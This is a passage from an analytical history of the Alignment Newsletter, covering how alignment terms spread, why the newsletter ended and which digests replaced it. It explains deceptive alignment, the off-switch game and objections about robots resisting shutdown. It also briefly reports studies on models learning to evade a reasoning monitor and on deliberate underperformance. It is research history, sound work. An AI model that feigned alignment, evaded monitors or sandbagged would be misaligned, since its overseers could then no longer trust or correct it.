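None of the evidence from these surveys and comments clearly comes from an academic outside the alignment community. The closest case is the college student, who hoped to work in computing ethics and was unsure about specializing in AI safety. But the student had already attended AI safety meetings at their college and did not expect to start research until the following year.

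The surveys were badly suited to finding academics with only a passing interest in alignment. Filan sorted respondents by their involvement in alignment, so a machine-learning professor in this group would have looked the same as any other interested person. The tools survey was for people who did alignment research or hoped to. Some respondents worked in academia, but about half of all respondents published their research mainly on the Alignment Forum, and one member of the team wanted to involve more academics who focused on alignment.

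Shah's 2021 survey had the best chance of reaching academics outside the field, because it was open to everyone on the mailing list. His 2019 sample suggested that researchers with no public interest in existential risk made up between 9 and 45 per cent of the list. If that was still true in 2021, and they answered at the same rate as everyone else, they would have sent between about six and 30 of the 66 responses. The real number was probably lower, because people in the field were more likely to answer. Shah did not say how many respondents were academics from outside the field or what they valued in the newsletter.

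On the EA Forum, a commenter who was not a safety researcher described the newsletter as an increasingly prominent "clearinghouse" for academic alignment research and worried that it might spread information that could do harm. In 2019, Shah agreed that the newsletter strongly amplified what it covered among AI safety researchers, but thought the effect was much weaker for everyone else.

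## Whether it set a shared vocabulary: following terms through the issues

While the newsletter was running, forum posts and machine-learning papers came to share several new terms. Shah could have contributed by coining terms, popularizing other people's, or explaining ones that readers had already met. We can usually tell who coined a term from the dates of posts, issues and papers, but those dates are much weaker evidence of how it spread. To find out whether his explanations helped, we need accounts from readers who mention them.

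| Term | First published | In the newsletter | Later use in papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesa-optimization, inner alignment | June 2019, on arXiv and the Alignment Forum | Issue 58, mid-2019 | Fairly common |
| Capability robustness and alignment robustness | August 2019, in a forum post | Issue 66, September 2019 | From 2021, under changing names |
| Assistance game | By 2019, for a model from 2016 | Issue 69, October 2019 | Often by researchers with ties to Berkeley |
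| Competence, alignment and coping with impacts | 2019, by Paul Christiano | Issue 74, November 2019 | Apparently rare |
| Low-stakes alignment | 2021, by Paul Christiano | Issue 149, spring 2021 | Apparently rare |

Shah coined none of these terms. He also covered most of the new ones so soon after they appeared that a later author could easily have read the original first.

### Mesa-optimization and inner alignment

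*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimization" and described it as a neologism. Hubinger and colleagues submitted the paper to arXiv on 5 June 2019 and also published it as a series of posts on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong. MIRI's *June 2019 Newsletter* (2019) announced the series and defined the term. Machine-learning researchers and forum readers could therefore both find the term without the Alignment Newsletter.

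Shah had probably known about the ideas for some time. Hubinger and colleagues thanked him, among many others, for feedback on earlier versions, and he wrote in issue 58 that he was glad the paper had finally come out.

He opened that issue of the Alignment Newsletter with an example that needed no background in alignment. Suppose we search through possible programs for one that plays tic-tac-toe well. We might first find programs that follow rules of thumb, such as taking the centre square. Eventually we might find minimax, an algorithm that searches through possible moves for the best one. Our search has produced a program that does its own searching. Hubinger and colleagues call the outer search the base optimizer and a program like minimax a mesa-optimizer. On AXRP (2021), Hubinger explained that "mesa" is a Greek prefix and the opposite of "meta".

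Shah then applied the idea to neural networks. Gradient descent searches for network parameters that score well on the base objective, which the designers chose. The resulting network might itself search for ways to achieve an objective, called its mesa-objective. The two objectives should lead to similar behaviour in training but may lead to different behaviour elsewhere, in which case the mesa-objective is only "pseudo-aligned".

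Designers therefore have to make the base objective match what people want (outer alignment) and make the mesa-objective match the base objective (inner alignment). Shah called deceptive alignment particularly worrying. This is when a mesa-optimizer with long-term goals knows that training could change it, so it pursues the base objective until training is over and then pursues its own. Hubinger gave nearly the same definitions of inner and outer alignment on AXRP two years later, so Shah's short version seems to have been accurate.

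Shah also passed on a less obvious point from the paper about task features that make a network more likely to learn rules of thumb. These features make a mesa-optimizer less likely to appear, but any that does appear is more likely to have the wrong objective. The chance of ending up with a pseudo-aligned mesa-optimizer is the product of these two probabilities, so a designer can't tell from this alone whether the features raise or lower it.

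Shah added mostly opinion. At the time, a misaligned mesa-optimizer was the existential risk that worried him most. He thought mesa-optimizers were quite likely if people built human-level AI, because gradient descent seemed too weak to produce such a system unless it first found a stronger optimizer. But he warned that nobody had a good definition of "optimization" or a clear example in an existing system. In the next entry he summarized a post by Abram Demski, who pointed out that some optimizers can't compare all their options, such as a heat-seeking missile, which steers without trying out every path. Shah thought most intelligence was more like the missile, which made the paper's picture of an explicit search look less typical.

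By January 2020, Shah had changed his mind and, in a draft newsletter entry, called it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers in the paper's sense. He agreed with a recommendation in a forum post to use the term "malign generalization" for any system that stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong objective there, whether or not it searches internally. He noted that the post's author had just discussed the subject with him, so their agreement was not independent evidence. The new term did not replace "mesa-optimization", which remained in use.

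Later explanations usually go back to the paper. *Mesa-Optimization*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum by Rice, Bensinger and Bloom, lists it as the primary reference. The paper is also the main source for Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers*, a popular introduction from 2022. Both use evolution as an example, as Shah had. Natural selection favoured creatures that reproduce, but it produced humans, who have other goals and use birth control. The shared example isn't evidence of Shah's influence, because all three were explaining the same paper.

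There is one clear case of a learner using issue 58. In *Motivating mesa-optimization*, Conmy recalled meeting the concept in the AGI Safety Fundamentals course and struggling to see why it was likely or important. In a background guide for people with the same difficulty, Conmy cited the newsletter's coverage of the paper when discussing how to define optimization. The newsletter thus helped explain a term that Conmy had already learned from the course.

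### From robustness to experiments

*2-D Robustness*, a forum post from 30 August 2019, came out of the same project. Its author had developed the idea with Joar Skalse, Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger, but it did not fit naturally into their paper. The post separates robustness of capabilities from robustness of alignment, whereas researchers usually treat robustness as a single measure of how well a system keeps working in situations unlike its training. In a new situation, a system may break, or it may remain competent and pursue the wrong objective.

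One commenter's example of simple breakage was a robot that does badly in a new setting, even by the reward its designers specified, because it can't find a good plan. A competent system with the wrong objective is more dangerous, since it might be able to stop people from shutting it down. So we might prefer some systems to become totally confused rather than stay competent. The post's author admitted there was no obvious way to measure the two kinds of robustness separately.

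Shah named issue 66, from 30 September, after this distinction. At least four other forum posts had linked to *2-D Robustness* by then, so the idea was already circulating among the people most likely to use it. Issue 67, a week later, was about environments for studying inner alignment failures. *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, an earlier list of proposals on the forum, had suggested finding out which substitute objectives models tend to learn, partly because a clear demonstration would help show the problem was real.

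One proposed environment was a maze with keys and chests, where the agent is rewarded for opening chests. Any key opens any chest, but each key and chest can be used only once. If there are always fewer keys than chests in training, each extra key lets the agent open another chest, so an agent whose goal is to collect keys will do about as well as one whose goal is to open chests. When keys outnumber chests, the extra keys are useless, and the difference between the two agents becomes visible.

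Shah had drafted a similar proposal, so he was helping to design this research as well as reporting it. In 2021 Koch, Langosco and colleagues published results from several such experiments, on arXiv in May and on the forum in June. They used deep reinforcement learning and changed one feature of each environment after training.

| Environment | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
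| CoinRun, a platform game | The coin was always at the far right | The coin was in a random place | Ignored the coin and ran to the far right |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese was always in the upper right corner | The cheese was in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a gem | The goal was a yellow gem | The maze had a yellow star and a red gem | Went to the yellow star |
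| Keys and chests | Keys were rare | Keys were common | Collected too many keys |

The CoinRun agent still avoided obstacles and enemies, so it had kept its skills. When Koch and colleagues examined the network, they found that it responded much more strongly to the wall at the right-hand end than to the coin. They also trained agents on levels where the coin was sometimes in a random place. They counted a capability failure when an agent died or got stuck, and an objective failure when it reached the end of the level without the coin. Objective failures became less common as the training levels became more varied. For this one game, the team had separately measured the two kinds of robustness that *2-D Robustness* had described but not measured.

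The results are less surprising than they may sound, because the experiments were designed so that two objectives earned the same or nearly the same reward during training, and the agent had little or no information about which one people intended. The experiments show that an agent can learn the unintended objective and pursue it skilfully, but they provide little evidence of how often this would happen if nobody had arranged for the two objectives to earn similar rewards.

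Shah covered the work in issue 153, three days after the forum post. He was glad that someone had finally run the experiments and especially liked the CoinRun example. In his draft of the entry, he listed objective robustness, inner alignment and mesa optimization as if they were alternative names for one idea, and advised newcomers to read the earlier posts or his summaries. Koch and colleagues were more careful, noting that people in the field defined these terms in two main ways, which they discussed in a separate post. One definition requires a model to contain a search with its own explicit objective. The other is based on how the model behaves in new situations, so it also covers models that contain no search.

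Others were confused too. Even if the newsletter helped to give forum writers a shared vocabulary, they still did not agree on what the terms meant. Later posts that link to *2-D Robustness* include "Clarifying inner alignment terminology" (2020) and "Clarifying the confusion around inner alignment" (2022).

The conference version, Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey's *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, was easier for machine-learning researchers outside the forums to follow. It presented the failure as a type of robustness problem, a subject they already studied, and its abstract didn't use the forums' terms "mesa-optimization" or "inner alignment".

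This is the archive's clearest path from forum discussion to academic research. Someone proposed an environment on the forum, Shah summarized the proposal, and the environment became part of a paper. But the people who used it in the paper already had ties to the community. Issue 74, from 2019, lists a post by Lauro Langosco on AI policy careers in Europe. He and his colleagues could have found the proposal on the forum, in the newsletter or through someone they knew.

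The term "objective robustness" didn't last. In a 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues called the failure "goal misgeneralization", and later papers tend to use that name. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, a long survey of the field, treat it as one of two main kinds of alignment failure, along with reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a flawed measure of what people want. They cite a 2022 work by Shah and Vikrant Varma for the point that goal misgeneralization can occur in any learning system. This is probably the DeepMind project that Shah had described on TalkRL as a way of convincing academics. If so, Shah helped bring the idea to them through his own research, whatever the newsletter contributed.

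### Assistance games

The term "assistance game" came from academic research. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley published a model of a person and a robot who share a goal that only the person knows. The robot has to learn the goal from the person's actions, and the person can act in ways that teach the robot. They called this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In issue 69, Rohin Shah wrote that a CIRL game was now called an assistance game.

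Most of that issue was about *Human Compatible*, a book by Stuart Russell, one of Shah's advisers. Russell argues that the usual way of building AI, giving a machine a definite objective, is dangerous because designers may specify the wrong one. In his view, a machine should instead try to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from human behaviour. Shah rearranged the argument for people who already knew about AI safety and left out much of what Russell had written for beginners.

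Shah also summarized the Off-Switch Game, which shows why uncertainty might make a robot accept being switched off. The robot can act at once, shut itself down, or wait and let the person decide. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to the person. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, the same as shutting down. A perfectly rational person would allow the action only when it is worth 10, so waiting is worth 5 on average. In general, if u is the value of the action, waiting for such a person is worth the average of max(u, 0), which is never less than the average value of acting or shutting down.

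If the person mistakenly makes the wrong choice one time in ten, waiting is still worth 4 to the uncertain robot. But a robot that is sure the action is worth 10 will now prefer to act, because waiting is worth only 9. A more uncertain robot is more willing to defer but less able to help.

Forum readers got the objections in the same issue. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had argued that a robot will eventually learn all it can about human preferences, then act on its best estimate and no longer have a reason to let people correct it. Ryan Carey had shown in a paper that a robot with false beliefs about the person's reward may ignore an instruction to shut down. Shah replied that both arguments are a problem only if the robot's beliefs are wrong. A robot that had correctly learned everything would already know, for example, that people don't like to be killed. He agreed that the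 objections would be worrying if designers could not give the robot reasonable starting beliefs, but he thought it a strong claim that they could not.

In his opinion of the book, Shah applied the forums' vocabulary to an academic argument. He wrote that inner alignment is a problem only for agents produced by a learning algorithm, and he suspected that it would not arise if AI developed as Russell expected. But he thought learning alone might produce powerful AI, in which case giving the system the right objective would not be enough. Hubinger and colleagues had published the term only about four months earlier.

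Shah probably helped forum readers understand assistance games, and the next issue was about agents that help people who are still learning their own preferences. But Russell's book was the more obvious way for the term to spread. According to Shah's summary of an interview, Russell wrote it for the general public, AI researchers and academics in other fields. The older name also survived. Four years after Shah reported the change, Ji and colleagues included a section called "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" in their survey.

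### Terms that spread less

The newsletter's support was not enough to establish a term. Issue 74, *Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts* (Shah, 2019), highlighted Christiano's division of the work of making AI go well into three parts. Competence is whether a system is good at what it tries to do, and alignment is whether it tries to do what people want. The third part is coping with AI's effects on the world, which is needed even if the systems are competent and aligned.

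Shah broadly agreed with this division. He argued that a system with the right motivation will hopefully check with people before it does anything unusual and irreversible, so it matters less if its capabilities sometimes fail. A commenter had already objected that an earlier version of the split between alignment and competence moved some crucial and urgent problems out of alignment.

The same issue had a section headed "Mesa optimization", about five months after the term first appeared. It included a post in which Hubinger named two further possibilities: "corrigible pseudo-alignment", in which a system tries to follow the base objective but misunderstands it, and "suboptimality deceptive alignment", in which deception would help a system but it has not yet realized this. The contributor Nicholas thought both seemed useful to keep in mind. Neither became nearly as familiar as the terms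 from the original paper, even though Hubinger had helped coin both sets and the newsletter had explained both.

In issue 149, Shah summarized a post in which Christiano criticized the distinction between outer and inner alignment. People often define outer alignment as finding a good reward function and inner alignment as robustly optimizing it, but they don't say whether the function has to reward the right behaviour in every possible situation or only in those that come up in training. If it only has to cover training situations, something else has to determine what the system does with new inputs.

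Christiano proposed a more precise problem, low-stakes alignment, in which no small number of the AI's decisions can do serious harm, although a large number together can. Developers can then keep collecting new data and retraining the system. It may make bad decisions in the meantime, but by assumption they won't be catastrophic. The main remaining difficulty is finding a reward function that leads to good behaviour after training. Christiano did not expect the assumption to be true in practice, but he hoped that solving the easier problem would help with the harder one.

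Shah preferred the low-stakes assumption to assuming that an AI is already trying to optimize the true reward. The low-stakes assumption is about the AI's environment, whereas the alternative assumes part of what researchers are trying to achieve. But the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" stayed in use, and "low-stakes alignment" remained a specialist term.

Christiano's complaint applies to newer vocabulary too. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking and the wrong-goal failure can be hard to tell apart. For example, a language model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless might later give someone detailed harmful advice. This is a wrong-goal failure if the reward was sound, but it is reward hacking if the people rating the model's answers favoured helpfulness over harmlessness, because the model was then doing what they rewarded.

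The more successful terms may have had an advantage because they name ways a system can go wrong. Researchers can build an environment to look for an agent with the wrong objective, and they need a name for what they find. Christiano's two proposals are ways of organizing research, which people can follow without using their names.

### Usage in 2025 and 2026

Several of the terms still appear in recent work. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) lists deceptive alignment among the problems that remain, along with goal misgeneralization, the later name for the failure in the CoinRun experiments. Großmann works at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, so academics well outside the groups that coined these terms now use them.

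That list cites a 2024 paper whose first author, Richard Ngo, was the newsletter's first outside contributor. Ngo may have come to understand the terms better while writing for Shah, but he was also an alignment researcher in his own right. Großmann could have learned them from the paper without seeing an issue of the newsletter.

Großmann also uses terms from academic work that appeared after the newsletter ended. Ji and colleagues divide the field into forward alignment, which means training systems to be aligned, and backward alignment, which means checking and governing them. Großmann repeats this division, which partly overlaps with the one Shah promoted in 2019. A survey was enough for the newer division to reach Großmann.

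Assistance games remain an active subject. *AssistanceZero*, a 2025 conference paper by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, presents them as an alternative to the usual ways of training AI assistants. It traces the idea to papers from 2014, 2016 and 2020, the last with Shah as first author. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents*, a list of recent research, includes *AssistanceZero* and one other paper with the term in its title. Russell is an author of both. Großmann cites the 2016 paper for the idea of learning an uncertain target from human behaviour, without calling it an assistance game. The term seems to have spread less beyond Berkeley than the forum terms have beyond the forums.

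The term "mesa-optimization" has also reached business readers. TDWI's *Understanding Mesa Optimization* (2026) explains it, along with deceptive alignment, to people who work with data and AI in companies.

### The risk of copying one editor

People can pick up a belief along with a term. Someone who often talks about mesa-optimizers, for example, may come to expect them in trained models without having looked at the evidence. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah raised a more general worry about information cascades, in which researchers who had all taken a belief from the same issue might become too confident in it because their colleagues shared it.

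A simple model shows how this can happen to sensible people. Suppose researchers announce in turn whether they think a claim is true, and each has private evidence that is right two times out of three. If the first two say the claim is true, the third should agree even if their own evidence suggests it is false, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so further agreement adds no information. The first two will both be wrong one time in nine, and everyone after them will then be wrong too. An editor everybody reads could have a similar effect if readers treated his opinion and their colleagues' agreement with it as separate evidence.

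Shah thought that only big ideas he repeated often might spread this way. His main example was his opposition to what he called the Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm of AI safety, after the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He did not define the paradigm there, but elsewhere he had argued against the idea that a very intelligent AI must behave as if it had goals of its own. After a year of the newsletter, the view he opposed still seemed quite common among researchers. He would also have been very surprised if researchers had adopted a paradigm only because others believed it, though he thought they might give other people's opinions too much weight.

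Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been making their case for years before the newsletter began, and many researchers already had an opinion about it. Shah's failure to change established views in a year therefore does not show that he could not have shaped opinions about something new. Mesa-optimization would be a better test of his influence, because almost nobody had a view on it when issue 58 came out.

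The commenter who considered the risk very low also argued that wide agreement could be a good sign. If nothing in the newsletter ever became widely accepted, the commenter reasoned, either the field was failing to settle its questions or Shah was leaving out the ideas it might settle on. Shah replied that he would be happy for people to agree with him when he was right, but was asking about cases where he was wrong. Another reader asked whether he still thought the same papers were important a year later. Shah said his opinions were becoming more stable, and considered writing a review every 25 issues, partly to check whether they were.

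One way to guard against a cascade is to say what you would think without other people's opinions. Shah did this in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, from August 2019. He made the 90 per cent estimate reported in issue 80 before taking other researchers' views into account, so readers could count it as one person's judgement. This was harder with the opinions he wrote for the newsletter, because he avoided strong criticism there and did not always give his full view.

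Shah's premise that nearly everyone in the field read his newsletter was also doubtful by 2022, because few of the paid researchers in Filan's survey had used it. The premise may have been closer to the truth in 2019, when the field was smaller.

Shah came to doubt that most powerful AI systems would contain mesa-optimizers and supported a different term, but people kept using "mesa-optimization". They may never have depended on his opinion, since they could learn the term from the paper, the forum and each other. Or his early enthusiasm may have helped to establish the term, and by the time he had doubts, too many people were using it for one editor to change that.

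## What its end shows: the stop, the replacements and the gaps

It is hard to judge from a before-and-after comparison what readers lost when the newsletter stopped in July 2022. Issues had been getting rarer since 2021, and other people started similar projects within weeks of the last one. OpenAI released ChatGPT four months later, and both AI research and public interest in AI's dangers then grew quickly. Nobody had measured how well forum readers followed academic work, or how well academics followed the forums, while the newsletter was running, so there is no baseline.

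### The last three issues

In issue 171, from January 2022, Shah summarized a long written debate on the forums between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, a former contributor to the newsletter. Yudkowsky argued that developers will keep improving AI until it can make plans that change the world. He said that making such plans requires reasoning about consequences and finding ways around obstacles. In his view, training selects for this ability without determining what goals it serves, and most goals give a system reason to seek power. Ngo replied that people might build AI systems that help with alignment research without being so dangerous, or that describe plans without carrying them out. Yudkowsky answered that a plan people do not understand can be dangerous whoever carries it out.

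Shah agreed that this kind of reasoning was a major danger but was more optimistic than Yudkowsky. He thought that measures like Ngo's might keep more intelligent systems safe for a while, that systems might end up with good enough goals without much effort, and that people would coordinate to avoid some of the riskiest projects. He wished the debate had focused on whether an AI that is not dangerous could do better alignment research. An academic who had never read LessWrong could have learned the main positions from this one entry.

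Shah then sent nothing for more than five months. He opened issue 172, on 5 July, by apologising and explaining that he had been really busy and was "a bit tired of writing" the newsletter. He intended to resume but did not think he could commit to a weekly schedule.

That issue contained only announcements. One was for a survey of alignment resources, almost certainly Daniel Filan's, since the Centre for Effective Altruism was a partner in both the announced survey and his. If so, Shah was sending his subscribers to a survey that rated his newsletter, which should have increased the number of respondents who had read it. The small number of paid researchers among its readers is therefore harder to attribute to the survey missing people who read the newsletter.

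Several of the job advertisements came from academics. Sam Bowman was hiring for a group at New York University, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and David Krueger each wanted a postdoctoral researcher. Another advertisement was for the Fund for Alignment Research, which hired contractors to help safety researchers, mainly those in universities. So academics outside Berkeley were already building alignment groups when the newsletter ended, which gave their students and colleagues another way to hear about the field.

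Issue 173 followed on 21 July, with two DeepMind papers on language models as its highlights. In the second, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more training data. Earlier researchers had estimated that the best number of parameters grows in proportion to C^0.74 and the best amount of data in proportion to C^0.26, where C is training compute. A developer with ten times the compute should then make the model about 5.5 times larger and use about 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both exponents were close to 0.5, so the developer should increase model size and data about 3.2 times each. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's Gopher and four times the data. With the same training compute, it did better than Gopher on a wide variety of measures.

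Shah used the result to reconsider forecasts of powerful AI. Getting more from the same budget suggests that such systems will arrive sooner. But forecasters who use biological anchors start from a guess about how large the model must be, and the new result implies that training a model of that size takes more compute than they had thought. If they change only that estimate, their forecast moves later. Shah was unsure whether they should change other parts too. He was still applying engineering results to arguments from the forums, which had made the newsletter useful as a link.

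The choice of papers was less reassuring, since at least four in the issue came from DeepMind, where Shah worked. In 2019 a commenter on the EA Forum had suggested that an independent organization produce the newsletter, partly so that readers would not have to worry about an employer's "spin". Shah's opinions were marked as personal, but by the end he was choosing nearly all the papers himself.

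### Why Shah stopped

Shah sent no more issues and does not seem to have explained why. His LessWrong index still described the newsletter as weekly in November 2025, and his EA Forum profile still mentioned it in the present tense in May 2026. Both pages were probably out of date, since the profile also gave an old job title. He kept writing short notes on LessWrong, collected in *rohinmshah's Shortform*, but they do not discuss the end of the newsletter.

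The apology in issue 172 is therefore the best evidence of his reasons. He had a demanding job and had lost most of his contributors, and each issue had once taken him about 15 hours.

In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah had distinguished good reasons for a newsletter to fail, such as nobody wanting to read about AI alignment, from bad ones, such as the writer losing motivation. By this standard, his own newsletter ended at least partly for a bad reason, and its end is not evidence that readers no longer wanted it.

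He had also written that projects should not proceed in "fits and starts" according to one person's motivation. If he decided to quit, he planned to keep writing for three months while he worked out what would happen to the newsletter. In fact, there were two issues in 16 days and no public handover. He may never have decided to quit and may just not have got round to the next issue. Either way, neither readers nor anyone thinking of replacing the newsletter could have known in August 2022 whether it was over.

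### Replacements that also stopped

Apart Research, a small AI safety organization, launched the closest replacement. In *Newsletter for Alignment Research* (2022), its staff announced ML Safety Updates, a weekly newsletter and podcast. They had already been making weekly videos for seven weeks, so they started about six weeks after Shah's last issue. They argued that existing newsletters either favoured particular topics or were out of date. They also thought that much relevant work, on subjects such as cybersecurity and robustness, never appeared in the forums' usual channels.

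The issue they published with the announcement covered both forum writing and academic research. They summarized Katja Grace's forum essay against the standard case for existential risk from AI and a reply to it, then reported research on making game-playing agents behave more morally. They promised to look beyond the forums and not to ignore an article because it had few votes there.

Apart's staff worried that if they stopped, the memory of their newsletter might discourage anyone from starting another. Shah had worried about failed newsletters for a similar reason. Apart's staff promised to announce any shutdown and to ask others to take over. According to Reletter's directory page *Apart Research*, the newsletter ran to 31 issues and, by 2026, had not appeared for about three years. One reader later wrote only that it "might be on hiatus", so any announcement of its end did not reach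 everyone. Reletter still describes it as active and weekly, so such labels are not good evidence that a newsletter is still running.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, began a weekly roundup of papers on the forums in the same period. *Newsletters* (Multicore and Shah, 2020), a wiki page on the Alignment Forum, lists at least four of Pope's roundups or reviews. The first has 41 points there, compared with 19 and 13 for two of Shah's issues. Forum readers evidently still liked summaries of academic papers. But Pope's series was also one person's project, and it did not become a lasting weekly publication.

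A project at Rethink Priorities, a research organization, had more support than the newsletter but also depended on one writer. An employee summarized the top posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum every week for about eight months, and a volunteer or colleague narrated the summaries as a podcast. In 2023 the summarizer took a management job at the organization. Although the series had an email list and a recent survey of its readers, it went on hiatus for an expected four to six months while Rethink Priorities reconsidered the format and looked for someone new to run it. Because the organization backed the series, readers did at least get an explanation and a list of alternatives.

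People who understand research well enough to summarize it often have their own research to do, and that can still take time away from newsletters. In August 2026 the writer of Against Moloch, another AI safety newsletter, warned that the next two issues would be shorter and less polished because of an unexpected chance to spend two weeks on a safety project in Berkeley.

### Publications that lasted

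The ML Safety Newsletter, founded by former contributor Dan Hendrycks, began before Shah stopped, so it is not strictly a replacement. In *MLSN #7*, the Center for AI Safety described the newsletter's purpose as covering empirical safety research in a way that would be "palatable" to machine-learning researchers in general. The issue's title mentions an example of "an emergent internal optimizer", and the issue covers evidence that language models do something like gradient descent when they learn from examples in a prompt. Forum readers would have recognized this as a possible mesa-optimizer, but the plainer title could introduce the idea to academics without that term.

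Hendrycks and Blair had published 18 issues of *ML Safety Newsletter* in about five years, an average of about one every three months. Alignment Research Feed, a website that lists new work, dates the nineteenth to 12 March 2026. Some gaps between issues were long, and one list of AI safety newsletters had classed it as inactive before it resumed.

The Center for AI Safety announced a second newsletter, for people without technical training, in *MLSN #9*. This became the AI Safety Newsletter, which comes out every two weeks and reached issue 86 on 24 November 2026. That issue covered Anthropic's plan to go public, lawsuits against AI companies and a change of chief executive at Nvidia, so the newsletter does not do the same job as a digest of research.

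*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a blog whose selections also appear on LessWrong, comes closest to Shah's coverage of papers. Its author concentrates on machine learning and the most advanced models, and draws mainly on arXiv and conferences. The issue on May and June 2026 covered a study in which researchers trained models on documents describing a system that monitors an AI's written reasoning. One model's rate of undetected deception on a test rose from 1.7 to 25.7 per cent. The blogger pointed out that the highest figures depended on documents that explained how to avoid the monitor, and that the effect collapsed when these documents made up only a tenth of the training data. Shah had considered this kind of independent judgement most valuable. Unlike him, the blogger mixes it into the summary, and one issue had to cover two months.

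*AI Safety Papers*, a newsletter by Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google DeepMind that shares its name with Ozzie Gooen's app, listed the same study in mid-2026. Other digests sort through arXiv papers in bulk. The Guardrail picks ten papers a week from several hundred, and the automated *Daily AI Paper Report (2026-04-30)* (2026) cut 211 candidates to 30, giving each a relevance score and a sentence of explanation. Its top choice, scored 95, examined how common safety fixes can hide bad behaviour that returns in certain contexts.

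Arb Research, a research consultancy, covers posts and papers together in a yearly review. For the third edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025), the team processed every arXiv paper on alignment they could identify, all the year's Alignment Forum posts and a year of Twitter. The review organizes 800 links by research agenda, explains the reasoning behind many agendas and includes published criticisms of some. Readers can search it on a website or in a spreadsheet. But the team spent only about two hours on each entry and said they were not specialists in most of the subjects.

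The table compares these publications with the newsletter by function.

| Publication | Papers for forum readers | Forum posts for academics | Independent opinion | Archive | Schedule | Latest known activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Newsletter | Yes | Yes | Yes, marked separately | Searchable | Weekly, then irregular | July 2022 |
| ML Safety Updates | Yes | Yes | Little | Past issues | Weekly | 2023 |
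| ML Safety Newsletter | Yes | Rarely | Little | Past issues | Irregular | March 2026 |
| *AI Safety at the Frontier* | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Past issues | Roughly monthly | Mid-2026 |
| Arb Research's review | Yes | Yes | Brief | Searchable | Yearly | 2025 edition |
| The Guardrail | Yes | No | A sentence or so | Past issues | Weekly | February 2026 |
| AI Safety Newsletter | Rarely | Rarely | Mostly on news | Past issues | Fortnightly | November 2026 |
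| Research organizations' own updates | Own work only | Own work only | No | Past issues | Often quarterly | 2026 |

Podcasts such as AXRP do some of what the newsletter did. An interview can explain one person's work better than a summary can, and the host can raise objections. But a listener spends an hour or two on one researcher's work and does not learn what everyone else published that month.

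### Whether someone else could have done it

In 2023 two forum users disagreed about how hard the newsletter would be to replace. One complained that safety researchers had to follow arXiv tools, company blogs and personal websites separately, and wanted all the relevant work linked from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. This user proposed that LessWrong hire someone part-time, who could also produce a newsletter, and did not think the job required Shah's competence. The other replied that it took "very rare skills", because summarizing well is hard and having interesting opinions about the papers is even harder.

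Shah's success in training contributors supports the first person's view on summaries. A competent part-time editor could probably have kept them up, and respondents to his 2021 survey had liked them more than the opinions.

Opinions are harder to replace, as the coverage of one paper shows. In spring 2023, Apart opened issue 28 of its newsletter with a theoretical study by Wolf, Wies and colleagues, under the heading "LLM alignment limitations". They claimed to have proved that if a language model has any chance of behaving in a certain way, some prompt can trigger that behaviour, and that longer prompts make it more likely. Apart wrote in its introduction that models such as GPT-4 "seem impervious to full alignment attempts".

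Shah discussed the same paper in *rohinmshah's Shortform*. He thought the claim could not be true in full generality and wished the abstract had hinted at its assumptions. He then offered a counterexample to the main theorem, but another user showed that he had misread a definition, and he marked that part of his argument as wrong. His complaint about the abstract did not depend on the counterexample, and it gave readers a reason for caution that Apart's introduction did not.

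The mistake also shows why he had kept strong criticism out of the newsletter. On the forum, someone corrected him in public and he could edit the note, which he could not have done with an email already sent to more than two thousand people. Shah still gave opinions on papers after the newsletter ended. Forum readers could find some of them, but former email subscribers who did not visit the forums would have missed them.

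### Other explanations for a gap

Even if researchers now find it harder to follow both literatures, the newsletter's end may not be the reason. There is now far more work than one person can read. The Guardrail considered 731 papers in one week of January 2026 and 1,352 in a week of February. At his old rate of about five minutes per item, Shah would have needed 61 hours to assess the January papers and 113 to assess the February ones, before reading any of them properly.

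These counts exaggerate the problem, because many of the papers had little to do with alignment. One of the ten that The Guardrail selected in February was about generating dialogue in different dialects of English. There were also far fewer papers in 2022, and Shah had already dealt with the volume by covering fewer articles. Growth is a good explanation for why there is no comprehensive newsletter today, but it does not explain why he stopped sending a selective one.

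Forum ideas also need less help to reach academics when the people who have them write papers. Redwood Research, for example, which was recruiting in issue 172, has close ties to the forums. In 2026, *AI Safety at the Frontier* covered a study of models that deliberately underperform, by researchers at Redwood, at Anthropic and in the MATS training programme. They trained such models first to imitate a weaker model's answers and then with rewards from a weak supervisor, and recovered 86 to 99 per cent of the models' abilities. The method worked much less well on a model that could tell when it was in training. A machine-learning researcher could find the study on arXiv without reading a forum post.

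The same is not true of ideas at an earlier stage. Arb Research tried to include them but admitted that its review mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", which people can already write papers about. Shah had sometimes explained less finished work, such as John Wentworth's post on alignment as translation. If academics lost anything when he stopped, it was probably this kind of entry.

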